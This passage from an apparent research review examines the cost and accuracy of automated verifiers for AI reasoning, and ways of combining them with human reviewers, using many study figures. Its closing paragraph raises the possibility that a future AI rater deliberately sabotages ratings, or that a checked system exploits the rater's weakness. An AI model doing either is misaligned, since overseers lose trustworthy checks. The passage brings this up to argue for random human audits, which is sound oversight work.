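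A PRM is the cheapest kind of verifier to run because it writes nothing. One reading of a nine-step proof produces all nine scores.

A critic also has to generate its reasoning one token at a time, and training can make that reasoning much longer. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter critics, rewarding them for correct verdicts and for feedback that helped another model fix a wrong solution. During training, one critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and the other's from 3,000 to 8,000. The trained critics scored 18 and 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than the models they started from. Tang and colleagues read the extra length as a sign of more detailed critiques, but they didn't test whether it caused the gains.

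Running a critic many times multiplies token use and often improves accuracy only slightly. When Tang and colleagues sampled up to 64 critiques per solution, accuracy rose by about 4% on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and less on olympiad problems. At 3,500 to 8,000 tokens each, 64 critiques use 224,000 to 512,000 tokens per solution.

The cost of checking also depends on how a verifier chooses among several proofs. In the experiment where o4-mini picked the best of its eight proofs, judging each proof separately takes eight judgments, and a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons. A tournament that compares every proof with every other takes 28. On the problems where Dekoninck and colleagues tried both tournaments, the full one did only about three points better than the knockout.

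#### Dollars per proof

Dekoninck and colleagues also report the cost of having models judge proofs. GPT-5 cost $117.77 for the 292 test proofs, or about 40 cents per proof. They don't state whether this covers one pass or the five used for majority votes, but five is more likely. The single-pass accuracy they report, 89.3%, must be an average over several passes, because 260 correct verdicts out of 292 would give 89.0% and 261 would give 89.4%. The cost probably covers all of those passes, in which case a single GPT-5 verdict cost about 8 cents. If it covers only one pass, a majority vote of five would have cost about $2.

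The table shows the cost per proof for the four commercial and open models that judged both the main test set and 560 proofs from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The main test set is mostly high-school competition problems.

| Judge | Main test set | Putnam proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 cents | 29 cents |
| GPT-5 | 40 cents | 16 cents |
| o4-mini | 10 cents | 9 cents |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 cents | 9 cents |

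More expensive models were not reliably more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost more than GPT-5 on both sets and was less accurate on both. On the Putnam proofs, o4-mini matched GPT-5's accuracy at about half the cost. The open model Qwen3-235B cost just over one cent per proof on the main set and was about as accurate as o3, which cost 32 cents. GPT-5's cost fell by more than half from one set to the other, so the cost of checking one kind of proof is only a rough guide to the cost of checking another.

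These are 2025 prices for 2025 models. Current prices will differ, but the cost gap between people and machines is so wide that this hardly affects the comparison. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, 40 cents pays for 29 seconds of a person's time.

Automated verifiers can be slow even when they are cheap. Gemini 2.5 Pro took up to 15 minutes to write a solution for Hard2Verify, and a critic that reasons at similar length could take about as long to check one. That delay would bother a developer waiting for a review, but not someone scoring thousands of traces overnight.

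### What it costs to train a PRM

A PRM's low running cost doesn't include the cost of its training labels. Developers who don't pay people to label steps usually label them by having a model finish partial solutions many times, which takes a lot of computing. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on the same 1,500 solutions, of which 1,040 had wrong final answers.

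The first method, adaptive binary search, repeatedly narrows the part of the solution that could contain the first wrong step. Han and colleagues' own method instead starts at the step where the model's uncertainty about its own words rises most, on the theory that models tend to make mistakes where their uncertainty is high.

| | Adaptive binary search | Starting from the most uncertain step |
|---|---|---|
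| Steps tested | 3,144 | 1,498 |
| Completions written | 104,980 | 69,250 |
| Tokens generated | 36.4 million | 21.8 million |

The newer method generated 40% fewer tokens, and PRMs trained on the two kinds of label scored almost the same on ProcessBench (40.3 and 40.7). The newer method still needed about 21,000 tokens for each solution with a wrong answer. At that rate, labeling the 40,000 solutions in the full training set would take nearly 600 million tokens. This doesn't include the tokens used to write the solutions, which Han and colleagues selected from 336,000 written by three models.

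Some of the savings come from assumptions that lower the quality of the labels. When a solution's final answer is correct, both methods mark every step correct without checking them, although such solutions often contain wrong steps. The newer method also looks for the most uncertain error, which may not be the first.

A similar PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 on ProcessBench. It had 264,000 training examples, compared with 40,000 for the other PRM, so it's unclear how much of its 16-point lead came from better labels. A PRM trained on 1.8 million examples without human labels scored 73.5, which suggests that developers can make up for the lower quality of cheap labels by using many more of them. They pay for the labels once, so the cost matters less the more traces the PRM checks.

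### Why the price per trace misleads

The price of running a verifier is usually a small part of what checking costs. Someone has to look at the traces it flags, including those with nothing wrong, and the errors it misses cost something later. Suppose a person reviews only the flagged traces. The average cost per trace is

c_v + f × c_h,

where c_v is the cost of running the verifier on one trace, c_h is the cost of one human review, and f is the share of traces that the verifier flags. That share depends on how common errors are. If a share p of the traces is flawed, and the verifier flags a share d of the flawed traces and a share q of the sound ones, then

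f = p × d + (1 − p) × q.

A verifier that flags 80% of flawed traces and 15% of sound ones would flag about 35% of a set in which 30% of traces are flawed (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.345). If a person reviews only the flagged traces and each review takes 50 minutes, as in the CriticGPT study, human review would average about 17 minutes per trace across the whole set, compared with 50 minutes if the person reviewed everything. In 100 traces, the person would read 24 flawed ones and 10 or 11 sound ones, spending almost nine hours on the sound ones, and would never see the other six flawed traces.

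At $50 an hour, the 17 minutes cost about $14.40, while the verifier costs perhaps 40 cents. Halving the verifier's price would save 20 cents per trace, whereas cutting its false-alarm rate from 15% to 10% would save almost $1.50. A free verifier that was otherwise the same but raised false alarms on 17% of sound traces would cost more overall than the 40-cent one.

False alarms can outweigh the main advantage of PRMs, which is that they are cheap to run. On Hard2Verify, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 56% of the fully correct solutions, while GPT-5 flagged 14%. If a person spent 90 minutes checking each false alarm, as long as a first grading takes, the PRM's would take up about 83 hours per 100 correct solutions and GPT-5's about 21. Even at 40 cents a solution, running GPT-5 on all 100 would cost $40. The rates are rough, since GPT-5's is based on 42 correct solutions and the PRM's apparently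 on 18, but the difference in human time far outweighs any plausible difference in computing cost.

#### The price of a missed error

The formula has no term for misses, so it favors verifiers that flag very little. If m is the cost of letting one flawed trace through, the full cost per trace is

c_v + f × c_h + p × (1 − d) × m.

In the example, 6% of all traces are flawed and unflagged. Reviewing only flagged traces saves about 33 minutes per trace over reviewing everything, so it is better if the harm from a missed error is equivalent to less than 33 / 0.06 minutes, or about nine hours, of work. A bug in a throwaway script would do much less harm than that, and a security hole in a released product could do far more. This assumes the reviewer catches every error in the traces they read. If they don't, reviewing everything would catch fewer extra errors, and the nine-hour threshold would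 be higher.

The next table applies the same calculation to real verifiers, using the rates that Pandit and colleagues report for whole solutions. It covers 200 solutions, of which 158 are flawed. The human hours assume 90 minutes per flagged solution. At that rate, reviewing all 200 would take 300 hours. The last column divides the hours saved by the number of flawed solutions that nobody reviews.

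| Verifier | Solutions flagged | False alarms | Flawed solutions missed | Human hours | Hours saved per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 154 | 6 | 10 | 231 | 6.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 131 | 5 | 32 | 197 | 3.2 |
| o4-mini | 112 | 1 | 47 | 168 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94 | 1 | 65 | 141 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 1 | 132 | 41 | 2.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B saves the most human hours of the five, because it approves nearly everything. Reviewing no solutions would save 300 hours and miss 158 flawed ones, or 1.9 hours saved per miss, so Llama is barely better than not checking. GPT-5 saves only 69 hours, because most of these solutions are flawed and a good verifier has to flag them. A verifier saves a person more time when most traces are sound, but then a larger share of its alarms are false. If 5% of the traces in the earlier example were flawed, review would take about 9 minutes per trace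 instead of 17, but the person would spend nearly four hours for each flawed trace they found, up from 72 minutes.

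## Combining human and automated review

A verifier's output changes how people read a trace, sometimes for the worse. The cost formulas above don't account for this, because they assume that a person who reads a flagged trace finds whatever is wrong with it.

A human-AI team shows *complementarity* when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A weaker and more common result is *human augmentation*, in which the person does better with the AI's help than alone. Suppose a reviewer judges 75% of proofs correctly, a verifier judges 88% correctly, and the reviewer with the verifier's help judges 82% correctly. The help improved the reviewer's accuracy, but letting the verifier decide alone would have been more accurate and cheaper. To test complementarity, researchers need scores for the person, the verifier and the team on comparable traces.

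Across many fields, teams of people and AI usually achieve augmentation, meaning they do better than people alone, but not complementarity, meaning they do better than either member alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two members (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

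The results varied widely. The average effect of teaming up was negative when teams had to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and positive when they had to produce something open-ended (0.19), though the positive average comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Accepting or rejecting a proof is the first kind of task, and writing a critique is closer to the second. The experiments covered subjects such as fake hotel reviews and bird photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about proofs and programs.

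### How a team falls below its better member

Suppose a verifier gives the right verdict on a share a of traces, and a person sees each verdict and makes the final decision. If the person overturns a share u of the right verdicts and a share w of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)w.

The team beats the verifier only if the person corrects more verdicts than they spoil, which means (1 − a)w must be greater than a × u. The table shows what share of the wrong verdicts a person must correct to meet this condition if they wrongly overturn 5% of the right ones.

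| Verifier's accuracy | Share of its wrong verdicts the person must overturn to break even |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | impossible |

People fall short of this in several ways. They may accept a false alarm or a mistaken approval, which lowers w, or reject a correct verdict, which raises u. They may also stop looking where the verifier has flagged nothing, and so miss errors they would have found alone.

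Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured the first two failures at Google DeepMind. Raters checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with help from an AI that searched the web. The researchers tested different kinds of help on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least sure. When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgment still got about 15% of the sentences wrong, compared with 29% for unassisted raters. When the AI was wrong, the same help made raters significantly less accurate than they were alone. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

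### Editing a critique

The third failure appears most clearly when a person starts from a finished critique and edits it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, the 29 developers reviewed small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted issues. The researchers compared 24 reviews written without help, 24 that started from a ChatGPT review, and 24 that started from a review listing every planted issue, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automated.

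ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers found a median of 50%, whether they worked alone or started from ChatGPT's review, so its help produced neither complementarity nor augmentation on these issues. If the developers had found their usual half and ChatGPT's misses had been unrelated to theirs, the combined reviews would have contained about 71% of the issues (1 − 0.5 × 0.58).

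Some of that shortfall may come from developers and ChatGPT finding the same issues, which limits what a second checker can add. But the assisted developers also seem to have searched less widely. In total, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the unassisted developers. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and found few planted issues that it had missed. ChatGPT was running GPT-4 at the time, and a better critique would have left them fewer errors to find. But developers who stay close to the critique could still overlook whatever it missed.

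Editing didn't save time either. Even developers who started from a complete list of issues took about as long as those who started from nothing, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) similarly reports that pull requests at one company took longer to close after it introduced automated reviews. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing real problems, but the study found no consistent saving of time or effort.

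Editing protects against false alarms because the person can delete them, as the contractors working with CriticGPT did. However, raters didn't clearly prefer the edited critiques to the model's own. Editing also lets the model draft comments while a person decides the verdict. Mahinpei and colleagues found that teaching assistants could use a model's feedback on proofs with major errors, although the model and the assistants often disagreed about the grade. This finding comes from the assistants' rankings of the feedback and doesn't show that they caught more errors with it.

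### Inspecting flagged steps

A verifier can mark suspicious steps for a person to judge. This is most useful for long traces, where a reader may never reach the faulty step or may lose track of what it depends on.

ReasonDiag, the system described in *When the Chain Breaks*, splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to list the earlier sentences that each one relies on. It checks factual claims by searching the web and logical steps by translating them for the solver Z3. It then draws the trace as a diagram, with suspect steps in red and lines to the later steps that depend on them. A reader can click a flagged step to see the evidence against it.

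In one session, a mathematics student used ReasonDiag to check a model's 97-step solution to a subtraction problem. She started from the final answer, which the diagram marked as depending on an error, and followed the red lines back to a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Someone reading from the first step would have had to notice that mistake among the model's repeated attempts to correct itself.

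The researchers tested the checking software on 13 traces, in which annotators had labeled 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. The researchers accepted more false alarms to catch more errors, reasoning that dismissing a flag takes less effort than searching a long trace for an unflagged error. A reader using the software would check about three flags for each real error it found and would get no alert for a fifth of the errors.

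It is still unknown whether people locate errors better with ReasonDiag. Sixteen participants used it on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. The researchers don't report how often participants were right or how long they took on each trace, and no group read only the plain text. The paper gives a score for the software but none for people working alone or with it, so the study can't test complementarity or augmentation.

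The result may also depend on what people see beside a flag. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help on the AI's least certain sentences, and only one significantly improved overall accuracy. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters chose correctly 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor hurt.

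This suggests that a verifier should point to a step and show the reader something they can check, such as a counterexample or a failing test, without stating its verdict. The issue summaries that Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges followed a similar rule, but nobody measured whether the summaries made the judges faster or more accurate.

### Independent checks and disputed cases

Having the person and the verifier judge each trace separately protects against copying. A third reader, or the same person on a second look, then settles any disagreements. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends a version of this, in which reviewers see the automated review only after submitting their own comments.

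Whether combined review beats the verifier alone depends on who settles the disputes. Suppose a person judges 80% of proofs correctly, a verifier judges 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 74% of the proofs, including 2% where both are wrong. They disagree on the other 26%, where the verifier is right on 18% and the person on 8%. Always accepting the verifier's verdict in disputes would give the same 90% accuracy as the verifier alone. To do better, whoever settles the disputes must be right in more than 18 of every 26, or about 69%.

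A resolver who is right in 80% of disputes would raise the team's accuracy to about 93%. If the person's and the verifier's errors had a correlation of 0.25, both would be wrong about 5% of the proofs, and the same resolver would bring the team to only 91%. Disputed proofs are also likely to be hard, so a resolver no more skilled than the first reader may not reach 80% on them.

How often human and automated graders disagree depends on the mathematics. GPT-5 disagreed with the judges on about 9% of competition proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a pipeline that helps a language model grade solutions to research-level problems in computational mathematics, some written as computer algebra or Lean code. On the code solutions, the pipeline raised the model's agreement with human evaluators from 54.2% to 63.3%, so people would still have to settle more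 than a third of the verdicts.

Independent checks also make sense when the aim is to list errors, as in code review, because each checker can find errors the other misses. Yang and colleagues report 82.1% for people and Claude Opus 5 combined on CRBugBench, a figure they got by pooling the agent's findings with the human reviews already in each project's history. If reviewers had seen the agent's findings first, they might have searched less, as the developers with ChatGPT's reviews seem to have done. The figure also leaves out the work of sorting real findings from false alarms.

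The drawback is cost. The person reads every trace from scratch, so the method saves no human time, and the disputes add more.

#### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A cheaper arrangement is to use the verifier's verdict when its confidence is high and ask people about the rest. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences. They ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence. Where the confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of several people instead. They compared all the verdicts with labels from high-quality human raters.

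| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The team achieved complementarity even though the AI was clearly better than the people overall. The people decided only 280 sentences, or 15% of the total. On those, their majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

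The size of the gain is less certain. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little. They also collected the evidence-assisted verdicts after the unassisted ones, when the pool of raters had had time to practice. In a later round, unassisted people had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the team without evidence reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and raters who were shown everything, including the AI's judgment and confidence, did worse than raters with no help. Dividing the work therefore looks like a more dependable source of the gain than assisting the raters.

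### Reorganizing the trace

Researchers can also change the trace's layout instead of using a verifier. This can help readers catch errors they would otherwise miss in a long text. Readers then have no verdict to rely on too heavily, but a neat layout may make them trust the trace itself too much.

Zhou and colleagues compared plain text with three interactive layouts of the same reasoning. One showed the steps one at a time beside a summary of the problem, with each quantity in its own color. Another presented the solution as lines of pseudo-code and tracked the value of each variable. The third drew the quantities as a graph, with arrows for the operations between them. Each participant used one layout for all ten solutions.

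| Layout | Right verdict | Right step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The verdict column is hard to interpret because nine of each participant's ten solutions were flawed. Someone who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. With only one correct solution per participant, the study also provides almost no evidence about false alarms. The step column is better evidence because participants had to find the error to score. Graph readers scored 19 points higher than plain-text readers on that measure.

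The average times differ by at most seven seconds, and none of the differences between pairs of layouts was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for verdicts, steps and times. Three measures would almost never produce the same value, so at least two are probably mistakes. The separate comparisons of each layout with plain text have their own statistics and still favor the interactive layouts on accuracy.

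Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found no such gain. His system prompts the model to write self-contained steps, each stating its goal, premises and partial result. Readers can click a step to see what it depends on, and if they report a mistake, the model rewrites the solution from that point. He recruited 122 people online and kept 80 after removing those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text, a possible sign of using outside tools. Each person judged four solutions that the open model Llama 3.3 70B had written for grade-school problems, two correct and two containing errors the model had made itself.

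Participants rated the structured steps as more useful and easier to use than ordinary ones, but those who read structured steps judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those who read ordinary steps. Schröppel's counts imply that 24 of the 37 people with structured steps caught neither of the two mistakes they saw, compared with 19 of the 43 with ordinary steps. With groups this small, both differences could be due to chance, but both are in the opposite direction from the improvement that participants thought they were getting.

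Length may be one reason Schröppel's results differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, as he suggests himself. His self-contained steps repeat their context, which made the solutions about three times as long, while the interactive layouts of Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same content. The results of Lim and colleagues loosely fit this explanation, since their readers did best with plain steps. Those readers located far fewer of the errors in solutions that began with a plan, and still said they would rely on them almost as much as on plain ones (3.88 against 4.04 out of 5). But the three studies differ in many other ways, including how common errors were and whether the researchers planted them.

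None of the three studies had an automated verifier judge the same traces, so they can show whether a layout helps people find errors, but not whether people and a verifier together do better than either alone. On grade-school problems, a current verifier might well beat every group in all three studies.

### When the verifier is much stronger than the person

When the verifier is far better than the person, whether the person improves the team's results depends largely on their role. The evidence mostly suggests that a team does worse than the verifier alone if the person has the final say on every verdict. The person can still help by handling only the cases where the verifier is weak, though the best evidence for this comes from fact-checking, not mathematics or code.

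#### The case that the gain disappears

When the AI was better than the person on its own, the teams in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the teams beat both members (g = 0.46). One set of experiments they discuss used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
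| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it override the AI at the wrong times. This fits the break-even table above. If a verifier is right 95% of the time, a person who wrongly overrides one in twenty of its correct verdicts must catch nearly all of its mistakes to break even. Someone who can't follow an olympiad proof is unlikely to do that.

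Better explanations may not help much. In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to team performance. The rounds run by Jain and colleagues also suggest that assistance that helps at first can stop helping as raters gain experience.

#### The case that it survives

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the losses are evidence about that arrangement. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their four results had a positive average (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be chance.

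The fact-checking result shows how human review can still help when the AI is better on average. The AI may be worse than people on an identifiable subset of cases, so people can review those while its other verdicts stand. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%, removing about 29% of the AI's errors. A proof verifier could provide a similar measure of confidence, such as the share of repeated runs that reach the same verdict, but none of the proof and code studies described here tested this approach.

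A weaker checker can also contribute more by listing errors than by giving a verdict, because adding a missed bug doesn't undo any of the verifier's correct findings. In CRBugBench, for example, human reviewers had caught some bugs that even the best agent missed. But people who start from the agent's list may not find those extra bugs.

#### Where the two cases meet

The main disagreement is whether a strong verifier's remaining errors are in the cases it is unsure about. Sending only those cases to people can't catch errors the verifier makes confidently. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that their AI made about 236 errors, of which only 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. Even perfect human raters would have left the other 125 uncorrected, which caps the human-AI team's accuracy at about 93.5%.

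As a verifier improves, it makes fewer errors, and a human reviewer may be less able to correct those that remain. If the verifier also repeats those errors confidently in every run, few of them will appear among the cases it is uncertain about. Researchers could test this by having experts judge a random sample of the proofs or pull requests on which the verifier was confident, without seeing its verdicts.

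Jain and colleagues give another reason to keep people involved, which average accuracy doesn't capture. A future AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, or have a weakness that the system it checks learns to exploit. It could then give wrong verdicts with high confidence, and people who reviewed only the uncertain cases would never see them. Reviewing a random sample of confident verdicts would give people some chance of noticing these errors.
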